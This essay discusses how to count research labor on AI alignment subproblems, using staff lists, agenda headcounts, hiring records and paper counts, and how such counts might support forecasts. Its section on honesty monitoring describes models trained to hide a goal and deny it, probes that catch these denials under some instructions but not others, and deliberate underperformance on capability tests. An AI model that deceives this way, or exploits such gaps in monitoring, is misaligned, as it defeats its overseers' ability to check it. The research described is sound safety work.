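# Estimating research labor on alignment subproblems and what it predicts

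## Person-years, subproblems and the forecast they are meant to support

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and how to tell when they do not. Some researchers change how a model learns, others devise tests for bad behavior or try to understand a model's internal workings, and a few do mathematics about agents in general. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, sorts this work into about 70 research agendas, some of which have very little in common.

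The proposed method is to estimate the labor spent so far on one line of alignment research, then use the record of labor and progress in other fields to forecast when that line will succeed.

People already reason like this about alignment as a whole. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that work on AI safety since 2001 totals between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. It compares this with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for the Apollo Moon landings and the rocketry that led up to them, and offers a guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done. Nearly all the effort figures are rough estimates from AI models, and two of the ranges for AI safety (3,500 to 7,900 and 12,000 to 26,000) do not overlap. This reasoning ought to be easier to apply to a single subproblem, since there are fewer people to count and there may be an agreed test of success.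 It could also be harder, because progress on a smaller subproblem depends more on work done outside it.

### Units of effort

A person-year is one person working full time on something for one year, or the equivalent in part-time work. FTE stands for full-time equivalent, the number of full-time workers that a mix of full- and part-time staff amounts to, so ten FTEs kept up for a year make ten person-years. National statistical offices take their rules from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which gives the formula

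FTE = full-time research staff + (research hours of everyone else ÷ standard full-time hours)

An employee who spends 30 percent of the year on research counts as 0.3 FTE. Someone who works full-time on research for six months counts as 0.5. Someone on a 40 percent contract who spends 60 percent of that time on research for half a year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. By convention nobody can exceed one FTE in a year, so a person who does research eighty hours a week all year still counts as 1.

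Headcount, the number of people, is easier to collect but worse for this purpose. It usually counts a person with posts at two institutions twice. It also depends on who is included. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, separates researchers, who conceive new knowledge and manage projects, from R&D personnel, a group that also includes the technicians and administrators who directly serve the research. Two honest counts of the same alignment team could differ a good deal just because they used different groups.

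Effort can be measured as a flow, the number of person-years spent per year, or as a stock, the total spent so far. A staff list gives the flow, but estimating the stock from it requires an assumption about past growth. If effort on a line of research has always grown by a factor of g each year, the stock is this year's flow plus that flow divided by g, by g², and so on, which adds up to g/(g − 1) times this year's flow. Arb Research gives a range of 10 to 50 FTEs for lie and deception detectors, with a midpoint of 30. If effort has grown by 20 percent a year, roughly the rate for the field as a whole, 30 FTEs today imply a stock of 180 person-years. If it has instead doubled every year, as it might in a young line of research, the stock is only 60.

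A subproblem is a part of alignment research narrow enough to have its own methods, papers and tests. The closest thing in the literature is Arb Research's "research agenda", which may be held together by a shared method, a shared aim or just a group of people who collaborate. Some agendas are much too big to be subproblems. For example, "iterative alignment", the tuning of model outputs that occupies the post-training teams at most labs, has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Other agendas overlap. Arb's review lists lie detectors separately from work on extracting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but does not say), but two publications appear under both headings, so adding the two headcounts probably counts some people twice.

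### Probes and honesty monitoring

Detecting dishonesty from a model's internal activity is about as well-defined a subproblem as alignment has. A language model turns text into text by way of a great many intermediate numbers, its activations. At each layer of the network, and for each word or fragment of a word, there is a long list of them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those lists to detect some property of what the model is doing. They collect transcripts that they can label as honest or false, run the model over them, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. For a linear probe, the simplest sort, the formula is

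score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets w and b. The probe is then cheap to run and requires no change to the model, which is much of its appeal, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of how such probes can fail, points out.

Honesty monitoring means checking, during testing or use, whether a model is stating what it represents as false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call such a statement a knowing falsehood. This is a narrower target than deception, since a model can mislead with true statements and can also say something false with no plan behind it. One of their experiments shows why it is useful to look inside the model. They asked two models with different hidden goals about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only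 one was lying, and with the models' written reasoning removed, nobody could have told from the text which one it was.

If this kind of monitoring worked, developers could use it to raise an alarm during safety tests or after release, and to reduce deception in training (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*). It might also catch a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities.

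Researchers mostly grade probes with two numbers. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of falsehoods a probe flags when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags, say, 1 percent of honest statements. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen falsehood gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Tractable, and solved to a standard

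A problem is tractable when added effort reliably produces measured progress on it. It is solved to a standard when some method reaches a stated level of performance under stated test conditions. The two are easy to confuse because fast progress makes any standard seem close to being met.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe two very different standards for lie detectors. Under what they call the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and moderate accuracy is enough, even if it actually detects general misbehavior rather than lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent confidence, so that a safety argument can rest on them. They judged that the methods they tested fall well short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope is still plausible.

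A forecaster who read that paper in June 2026 might have predicted that, in October, more training data would still be improving probes and that probes would meet the strong hope. The prediction about data came true. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts, and the probes' detection of sabotage by AI agents was still improving at the top of that range.

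The prediction about the strong hope failed, and the same paper shows why. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company and to deny doing so. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, their probe flagged 94 percent of the denials when the model's instructions identified the user as a business customer, but only 2 percent when they identified a free user, perhaps because the model does not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. So when the probe flags nothing under one set of instructions, that is little evidence about what the model would represent under another, and it is not obvious that more training data would help. Honesty monitoring was tractable over those months, by this measure at least, but it was not solved to the forecaster's standard.

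### From effort to a date

Getting from a count of labor to a forecast takes six inferences, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Draw the subproblem's boundary, deciding which work counts. A tight boundary leaves out work that the solution will depend on, while a loose one lets in labor that never bore on the problem.
2. Estimate the effort so far in person-years. Public records miss people, and a flow converts into a stock only with a guess about the past.
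3. Measure progress on a test that means the same thing from year to year. Scores can rise because the test is easy, or broken, while the real problem stays where it was.
4. Choose a model that links effort to progress, usually from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its base rate. The subproblem may not belong with those cases, particularly if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.
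5. Project future effort. Budgets and fashions change, and so does the amount of work that one person can do in a year.
6. Read off the date at which projected effort reaches what the standard requires. A single date hides how wide the accumulated error has become.

Some invented numbers show how these interact. Suppose a probe misses 8 percent of falsehoods, the standard is 1 percent, and misses halve each time the stock of effort doubles. Going from 8 to 1 percent takes three doublings. If the stock is 180 person-years, the target is 1,440, and a flow of 30 person-years a year, growing at 20 percent annually, reaches it in a little over 11 years. Suppose instead that the stock is really 60 person-years, because the subproblem is younger than it looked, while the current flow, its future growth and the test results stay the same. The target drops to 480 person-years and the wait to about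 six and a half years. The lower estimate of past work brings the date forward because it implies that each halving took less work.

How much an error in the stock matters also depends on how fast effort was growing in the comparison case. The highest estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is more than seven times the lowest. Rocketry passed through that whole range between about 1945 and 1954, so in the Apollo comparison the uncertainty amounts to less than a decade, and the paper's author takes some comfort from this. Steam-engine safety passed through the same range between about 1870 and the end of the century, going from at least three-quarters of the work left to more or less finished. In that comparison, the count is too uncertain to establish whether most of the work remains or almost none.

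Errors in measuring progress can be just as large. Cooney and colleagues replicated a 2025 probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a 1 percent false-positive rate. When they corrected a mistake in the released code for setting the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2 percent. A forecaster relying on the original figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

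Smith and colleagues raise a more basic problem that fixing bugs won't solve. Testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that are clearly deceptive and examples that are clearly honest, and they argue that the field doesn't have enough of either. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may be responding with something like a reflex, and a prompt meant to induce lying sometimes seems to change what the model believes instead. Trying to detect only knowing falsehoods avoids the question of intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

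Forecasts of research effort have a small track record. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) reports that a 2022 model predicted 484 FTEs in technical AI safety for 2025, while a later count found 604. The forecast was 20 percent below the count, though some of the gap probably reflects a longer list of organizations rather than extra hiring. Person-years may also be becoming a less accurate measure of effort. Hollinsworth and colleagues report using AI tools to generate datasets, write software and interpret results, and a count of their staff would not include that labor.

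### Who would use the answer

Funders mainly need to know about tractability. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that paid for both the Arb Research review and the *Telling FIBS* experiments, has to decide whether another ten person-years on probes would achieve more than ten on something else. The kind of work matters as well as the amount. If Smith and colleagues are right that designing evaluations is the main bottleneck, the money should go to better test cases before more detectors. For the whole field, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence of a problem the size of the Apollo program would justify a dramatic increase in funding, and that evidence of something closer to impossible would justify enforcing a pause in AI development. New researchers, for whom Arb Research partly wrote its review, face a similar choice about what to work on in their careers.

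Knowing when a method will meet a given standard is more useful to a research manager at an AI lab, because a monitor finished a year after a model's release is too late for that release. A late date would be a reason to keep people working on alternatives, such as having a second model read everything the first one writes.

Forecasters want to know the probability that honesty monitoring will reach a given standard before AI systems arrive that can deceive their developers and have some reason to. Data on research effort would be worth collecting for them if it led to a different estimate from what people in the field already guess.

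## Counting people: staff lists, research-agenda headcounts and hiring records

The most detailed public count of people in AI safety is the spreadsheet behind *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Its author, Stephen McAleese, listed every organization he could find that does technical AI safety research, which includes work on securing AI systems against attack as well as alignment. For each organization, he recorded the founding year, the type of research and the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). He estimated FTEs by checking the organization's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the people associated with them, then making what he calls "an intuitive guess".

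The list has about 70 organizations and 629 FTEs. Three of the organizations had stopped technical research by 2025, which leaves 604 active FTEs. A curve fitted to the yearly totals since 2010 grows by 21 percent a year. A second list, covering policy, governance and advocacy, has about 500 FTEs.

More than half of the active technical organizations on the list have five FTEs or fewer, while six others have 210 between them (the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the testing organization METR, Google DeepMind, Apart Research and the interpretability company Goodfire). The total therefore depends heavily on a few guesses, one of which was wrong at first. A reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, at 10 and at 40 FTEs. McAleese agreed that this was a mistake, and the corrected list has it once, at 30.

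Readers thought some other entries were too low and others too high. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list had 30. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. The non-technical list included 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone at the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged on the list.

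It is also unclear how well the list measures research labor. It includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, and 18 at Constellation, a research center that hosts other people's projects. Some of them presumably support research without doing any. The list also leaves out people like a professor who spends half the week on alignment in a group that isn't known for safety work. McAleese accepts that people who work on safety some of the time could add a good deal to the total.

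His 2022 forecast of 484 FTEs was 20 percent below the 604 on the list. However, 243 of those FTEs are at organizations founded in 2023 or later. The forecast looks better given that anyone making one in 2022 had to allow for groups that did not exist yet. This is only one forecast, and the same person made both the forecast and the count used to check it.

The worst limitation for forecasts about a subproblem is that each organization gets a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company, including ones for evaluations, character and model welfare. The 122 FTEs in the interpretability rows therefore include people who do other work, and they omit Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who fall under "misc".

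### Working backward from today's staff

The spreadsheet has no staffing history, so in 2025 McAleese assumed that every organization had always been its present size. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and is listed with 30 FTEs, so this assumption gives it 30 safety researchers in 2010. It also gives a total of more than 50 for the whole field in 2015. A reader who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

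In 2022 he had used a straight-line rule instead, under which an organization starts with one FTE and grows by the same amount each year until it reaches its present size. Under the constant-size rule, which multiplies each organization's staff by its age, the list gives about 2,900 person-years up to 2025, compared with about 1,600 under the straight-line rule.

McAleese's 2022 count of about 300 technical FTEs offers a rough check on the two rules. Projecting the newer list back to 2022 gives 386 under the constant-size rule and about 160 under the straight-line rule. The straight-line estimate looks much too low, perhaps because, as McAleese suggests, some organizations grow quickly and then level off. The constant-size estimate is too high but closer, and the gap is smaller if the 2022 count missed people, as it probably did.

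A reader pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. His 2022 estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, but his 2025 estimate for the same year was more than 100. The reader suggested that each new survey finds people who had already been working for years, and that if the pattern holds, the true number for 2025 is 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, or between 900 and 1,200.

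McAleese replied that he had both added organizations to the list and changed the rule. The rule change alone is enough to explain the jump in the 2016 estimate. Under the straight-line rule, the longer 2025 list gives only about 34 FTEs for that year, well within his original "fewer than 50". So the upward revisions are poor evidence that the present count is too low. The staffing of the big AI companies is better evidence of an undercount.

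### Headcounts by research agenda

Arb Research estimated how many people work on individual research agendas. These are the only published figures at roughly the level of a subproblem, but they are vague. Of the 70 or so agendas, 63 have a figure, usually a range. A third of the entries are either "1–10" or "10–50", and a few are just "100+".

The team spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they collected more than 3,000 links, filtered them first with language models and then made a full pass by hand. Ten friends in the field then reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew. These steps don't include a rule for calculating FTEs, so the ranges are best taken as order-of-magnitude guesses by people who had read a great deal.

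Some errors got through. Someone from the company AE Studio reported that the titles given for the three publications under its agenda did not exist, although the links led to real work.

Comparing the review with the previous year's edition shows how rough the headcounts are. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), which allowed about an hour per entry, estimated that more than 1,000 FTEs worked on iterative alignment, the work of the post-training teams. A year later the estimate was more than 500, but it is very unlikely that this work halved in 2025. The estimate for red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, meanwhile rose from 10–50 to more than 100. Some of that increase may be due to hiring, but the two estimates aren't enough to tell how much.

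Adding up the lower ends of the ranges for all 63 agendas gives 1,142 FTEs. The upper ends come to 2,872, with "100+" counted as 100. Neither total includes the post-training teams. Even so, the sums are between 1.9 and 4.8 times McAleese's 604. The gap varies a lot by area:

| Area | McAleese, active FTEs | Arb Research, sum of lower ends | Arb Research, sum of upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and other work on model internals | 122 | 384 | 934 |
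| Evaluations | 100 | 361 | 690 or more |
| AI control (getting safe work from models that may be misaligned) | 11 | 5 | 50 |
| Theory | 12 | 14 | 73 |
| All areas with a figure | 604 | 1,142 | 2,872 or more |

The counts are fairly close for control and theory, where most of the people McAleese counted work at a few small, specialized organizations. They differ more where the work happens inside large companies and university departments, and where Arb divides it into many agendas.

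Some of the excess is double counting. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, is listed under at least five agendas. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" each list 30 to 60 FTEs and begin with the same seven names. One of the seven is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who presumably doesn't work on interpretability full time. Nobody has measured the overlap across the whole review. If the average person appears under two agendas, the total falls to between about 570 and 1,440, and McAleese's figure is near the bottom of that range.

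The rest of the difference between the two counts comes from who each one includes. Arb searched for papers that mention alignment or AI safety, so it picked up academics whose departments would not be on a list of safety organizations. McAleese includes companies that sell protection against attacks on AI systems, and Arb would leave out some of their work because it concerns misuse.

Adding up all the lower ends, or all the upper ends, also exaggerates the uncertainty in the total, because it assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the sum would probably be fairly close to 2,000 before any correction for overlap. Errors can't cancel this way in the estimate for a single agenda, so a range like 10–50 still leaves its headcount uncertain by a factor of five.

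### What lab staffing and hiring records add

For the big companies, McAleese estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and gave no figure for xAI. He based these estimates on the companies' published research agendas and on the teams he knew to be working full time on safety. He said the figures might be too low because the companies had been growing so fast.

In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people work on safety at the leading AI companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. It also cites reports of around 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

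Replacing McAleese's 85 with 373 would raise his total from 604 to 892, but the two numbers do not cover the same jobs. As Mentat points out, Olson does not define a safety role, so the count could include policy staff or the trust-and-safety teams that deal with abusive users. This may explain most of the gap between 15 and 200 at OpenAI, which is far too large to be the result of six months of hiring. Arb Research gives only upper limits for the safety share of staff at five companies, ranging from under 1 percent to under 5 percent. Olson's average is consistent with these limits, but they are too loose to confirm it.

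Other public records have limits too. A team page works well for counting staff at a nonprofit with a dozen people, but badly at a company with thousands. Counts based on professional profiles depend on how people describe themselves. McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, growth of about 88 percent a year. In his model, the staff of non-technical organizations grows by about 30 percent a year. Part of the difference may be real growth outside those organizations, but tags are easy to add, and many people probably added this one when the subject became popular.

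Job adverts are easy to collect and give some evidence of a company's plans. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the open positions at the leading labs in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. They also report that OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 percent of its total, which implies around 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

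Those percentages do not separate safety research from the research that makes models more capable. Adverts also give no information about the staff a company already has. Denain and Hutcheson note that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advert might lead to ten hires or none. Adverts are more useful for projecting future effort than for measuring past effort, but mainly for whole companies. A forecast for a team of ten would depend on whether one or two adverts happened to be up that week.

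Training programs offer a better check on McAleese's growth rate of 21 percent a year, which would add about 130 people to a base of 604. Research fellowships in AI safety were on course to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. MATS reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If every program did as well, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in a year.

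These figures cannot all describe the same field. Some people do two or three fellowships, while others go into policy or spend a year looking for a job, and a program as selective as MATS probably places a larger share of its graduates than most. But at least some of the discrepancy probably comes from people missing from McAleese's list, such as doctoral students, independent researchers living on grants, and engineers at companies with little or no safety team.

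The fellows also do research during training. If each spent three months on it full time, this would total 500 to 625 person-years in 2026, about as much as McAleese's entire count for 2025. The true figure is probably lower because some programs are part-time. A beginner may also achieve less in three months than an experienced researcher, but a person-year as usually defined doesn't account for this.

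### From a yearly flow to a total

The sum that turns a flow into a stock is simpler if growth is continuous. Let F be today's flow, and let g now be the continuous growth rate. At a time t, counted in years from now and so negative for the past, the flow was F·e^(gt). Adding this up over the whole past gives

stock = ∫ F·e^(gt) dt, from t = −∞ to t = 0, which equals F ÷ g

Growth of 21 percent a year corresponds to g = ln 1.21, or about 0.19. With F at 604, the stock is 604 ÷ 0.19, or about 3,200 person-years. Adding up whole years, with all of the current year counted at today's staffing, gives closer to 3,500. The row-by-row sum of McAleese's list under the constant-size rule gave 2,900, so the formula summarizes his data reasonably well, though errors in the data also affect its result.

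At this growth rate the flow doubles every 3.6 years, so half of all the work ever done was done in the last 3.6 years. The stock therefore depends more on how many people the big labs employ now than on whether Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers or three in 2010. With Olson's lab figures in place of McAleese's, F is 892 and the stock is about 4,700. If McAleese's count is too low by 50 to 100 percent, as his reader suggested, the stock is between 4,800 and 6,400.

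A mistake in the growth rate has the opposite effect. The list implies 154 FTEs in 2020, so growth since then has averaged 31 percent a year, well above the rate of the fitted curve. Using that rate in the formula cuts the estimated stock to about 2,200, because faster growth implies fewer people at work in the past. That estimate is too low, since the list has around 50 people at work from 2010 onward, while steady growth at 31 percent would imply about ten in 2010.

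McAleese's count dates from September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it organization by organization. If the field has kept growing at 21 percent a year, it had about 760 technical FTEs and a stock of about 4,000 person-years by December 2026.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, from March 2026, gives a far wider range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. The estimates come from AI models that were asked to adjust McAleese's figures to include anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety, counted in proportion to that time. Some runs also drew on other sources. The last column of the table below multiplies each estimate by 0.19 to show how many people would have to be working today if the field had always grown at 21 percent a year.

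| AI model and data | Person-years so far | Workforce this implies today |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, keeping to McAleese's criteria | 5,000–7,500 | 950–1,400 |
| ChatGPT, mainly McAleese's data | 3,500–7,900 | 650–1,500 |
| Claude, mainly McAleese's data | 3,800–12,600 | 700–2,400 |
| Claude, with other sources, first run | 4,500–12,000 | 850–2,300 |
| Claude, with other sources, second run | 5,300–8,700 | 1,000–1,650 |
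| ChatGPT, with other sources, first run | 9,000–23,000 | 1,700–4,400 |
| ChatGPT, with other sources, second run | 12,000–26,000 | 2,300–4,900 |

The final range goes from the lowest to the highest of these figures, excluding the run that kept to McAleese's criteria. It includes another 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how neural networks learn, on the grounds that safety work on language models depends on it. The geometric mean is about 10,000.

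The author could not find a clear reason for the disagreement between the AI models. Most of it lies in the multiplier each one applied to McAleese's data to account for omissions and looser criteria. Relative to a stock of 3,200, the estimates imply multipliers from about 1.1 to more than 8. There was little evidence for choosing a multiplier, so the width of the range mostly reflects ignorance about part-time and unlisted researchers.

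Even the run that kept to McAleese's criteria came out well above 3,200, possibly because it included policy and governance staff. Under the constant-size rule, McAleese's non-technical list adds up to about 2,400 person-years. Adding the 2,900 for technical work gives 5,300, just inside Claude's range.

The upper end implies a workforce of about 5,000, which is hard to reach by counting people anyone has located. Arb Research's upper estimates, which include a lot of double counting, total 2,872, and adding 1,000 people for post-training teams brings that to less than 3,900. Reaching 5,000 would require well over a thousand more, perhaps academics who work on the reliability of AI systems and don't call it safety. They may well exist, but including them would make the estimate cover a much broader field than the one McAleese set out to count. For technical work by people who would describe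 it as AI safety, a total of 3,000 to 6,500 person-years by late 2025 seems more likely.

The formula needs more care with a single subproblem because it assumes growth goes back forever. For a field that began T years ago, the stock is (F ÷ g) × (1 − e^(−gT)). With g at 0.19, this correction lowers the stock by less than 1 percent if the field began 25 years ago, but by 47 percent if it began four years ago. A four-year-old line of research with 100 FTEs therefore has a stock of about 280 person-years, where the simple formula gives 530. Even 280 assumes 47 people started on the first day. If staffing rose in a straight line from zero to 100, the stock is 200 person-years.

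## Estimating effort from papers and grants

Staff lists miss doctoral students and part-time professors, but these researchers still publish under their own names, and somebody pays for their time. Paper databases and grant lists can therefore capture some of their labor. Neither source records person-years, so estimating them from papers or grants takes several guesses.

### Turning papers into person-years

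The calculation starts with a set of papers on the subproblem and counts the author places on them, so that someone with three papers fills three places. Each place then stands for some fraction of a year's work:

person-years = N × (p ÷ c) × a × t ÷ k

*N* is the number of papers a search returns. The precision, *p*, is the share of those papers that belong to the subproblem, and the recall, *c*, is the share of all papers on the subproblem that the search finds. The variable *a* is the average number of author places per paper, *t* is the fraction of a year's work that each place represents, and *k* is the share of the work that ends up in papers of the kind the search covers.

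The alternative is to count unique authors, U, and multiply by the average share of the year that each gave to the subproblem, s:

person-years = U × s ÷ k

The two versions agree if s equals t times the number of papers per author, but search errors affect them differently. A search that misses a fifth of papers at random will still find, on average, 124 out of 125 people who wrote three relevant papers. Irrelevant papers distort a count of unique authors more, because each one can add several people who never worked on the subproblem.

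The hardest term to estimate is s, since papers rarely record how long anyone spent on them. One approach is to divide the number of papers an author published on the subproblem in a year by their total for that year, then multiply by the share of their time that goes to research. A professor with two relevant papers out of eight, who spends half her time on research, counts as 0.125 FTE. This assumes that every paper takes the same amount of work. Finke considers a similar assumption the biggest fault of his count of lab publications in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, and suggests weighting papers by their number of authors.

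Even with full author lists, estimates of effort can be very uncertain. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the entry for work that applies simple interpretability tools to practical safety problems, lists three outputs with 8, 5 and 35 authors. These are 47 different people, because Neel Nanda is on two of the outputs. If each person spent a quarter of the year on them, the three outputs took about 12 person-years. The same entry gives an estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. To reach even 30, all 47 people would have had to spend nearly two-thirds of the year on this work. Seven of the ten people named in the entry did not author any of the three outputs, so the FTE estimate presumably includes a good deal of work beyond those outputs.

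If the errors in the formula's terms are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up to the square of the logarithm of the total error. If t and k could each be wrong by a factor of 2 and p ÷ c by a factor of 1.2, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 2.71. A perfect search would remove the error in p ÷ c, but that would only reduce the total to 2.67. A forecaster with a decent search would do better to ask twenty authors how they spent their year than to keep improving the search.

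### Choosing the papers

*Identifying AI Research*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares four ways of selecting papers: keywords, field-of-study codes in a database, a trained classifier, and clusters in a map of the scientific literature. Language models can now be used to select papers too.

Keyword searches are simple but return irrelevant papers. According to *Methodology*, Arb Research's search for "alignment" also returned papers on sequence indexing, which the team had to filter out. To find work that used other words, the team collected everything by about 120 known safety researchers. This helps find more of the relevant work, but it favors people whom the field already recognizes.

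*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a better idea of how much a keyword search can miss. Working for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if a company's website featured it or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They looked for papers that weren't on the websites by searching a preprint server for particular words in titles.

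In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post about the study, *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said the results missed about half of his company's interpretability output. He listed three papers that clearly belonged and two more that fit a looser definition. Delaney replied that most of them had no search term in the title and no link from the company's website. He decided against adding them, because nobody had checked the other companies in the same way.

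A bug caused a larger error. The first version of the study included 61 papers, and the corrected version includes 80, or 31 percent more. IAPS's web page for the study still lists 61.

A language model can read every title and abstract, so the results don't depend on a few keywords. In *AI on AI* (2024), a GPT model identified AI publications with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 96 percent for a smaller model trained for the task. But deciding whether a paper is about AI is much easier than deciding whether it is about AI safety. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare topic, because if 3 percent of papers are about safety, a program that labels every paper "not safety" is 97 percent accurate.

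The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the same Georgetown center, has published the most detail about a safety classifier. ETO's *Documentation* reports that staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to build a classifier with a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent. Other researchers at the same institution independently labeled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label only 75 percent of the time, so the classifier was trained on labels that were themselves uncertain.

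With these scores, p ÷ c is 0.92, so the errors mostly cancel in the total. For every 1,000 articles it flags, the classifier wrongly includes 269 and misses about 185 that belong. The errors can't be relied on to cancel within a subproblem, because the wrongly included articles are probably on different topics from the missed ones.

The classifier's precision may also be worse in practice than in the test. ETO's published scores imply that about 31 percent of the test articles were about safety, but the classifier flags only about 3 percent of AI articles in the full database, or about 56,000 of 1.85 million. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the articles that are not about safety, it makes about 18,000 mistakes and its precision is 68 percent. If it wrongly flags 2 percent, its precision is only 36 percent. A forecaster could estimate the actual precision by reading a random sample of a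 few hundred flagged articles.

### The main counts of safety research

The figure of 56,000 comes from the newest edition of ETO's Research Almanac, which covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes the previous edition, which had about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 percent of AI research.

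Comparing the two editions is a bad way to measure growth. The earlier one credited about 13,500 articles, or 30 percent, to American authors, so the American count has apparently fallen while the field grew. A change in the data is a more likely explanation than a real decline, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations.

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* uses a deliberately broad definition that includes robustness, explainability, bias, and systems that work well with people, but usually leaves out privacy research and arguments about what fairness means. The car-parts manufacturer Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. At half a person-year per article, ETO's total would be 28,000 person-years over six years. That is more than the highest estimate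 in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* for all work since 2001, so ETO is evidently counting a different field.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, from 2026, uses a narrower definition and covers only the three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. One class was for fairness, and another was for truthfulness and explainability. The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety and sorted those into 17 topics.

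| Topic | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Company papers in the IAPS study, January 2022–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 19 |
| Alignment training, human feedback and scalable oversight | 621 | 31 |
| Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 783 | 10 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 9 |
| Deception, scheming, honesty and power-seeking | 34 | 6 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 0 |
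| Control | 9 | 0 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 5 | 1 |

The categories only roughly match, and the table leaves out a few small ones. "Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge.

For 2019 to 2024, the conference count includes 585 safety papers, while ETO has almost a hundred times as many. Most of this gap exists because ETO's database has nearly 60 times as many AI articles overall. The definitions also differ a lot, but they explain less of the gap, since safety made up about 2 percent of conference papers in those years and about 3 percent of ETO's AI articles.

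Conference papers are also a poor record of some kinds of safety work. The conferences accepted only nine papers on control in more than seven years, but Arb's review lists 22 outputs on control for a single year. Much of the field's research appears as preprints, reports or blog posts. Comparing labor on control and interpretability by conference counts would therefore make control look far smaller than it is.

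The conference data are better evidence about who is missing from staff lists. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. By 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The search misses perhaps 10 percent of affiliations, but even allowing for that, roughly five in six papers show no sign of a connection. Most of their authors probably don't work at organizations on McAleese's list.

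It is less clear how much labor they add. The number of safety papers at these conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, much faster than the 21 percent annual growth in staff that McAleese estimates. Some of the increase is new labor from people outside the safety organizations. Some may come from researchers who changed topic for one paper, or who described similar work differently once safety became popular. Counting papers does not separate these cases, so an estimate with a fixed value of t would include thousands of person-years that reflect only a change in fashion.

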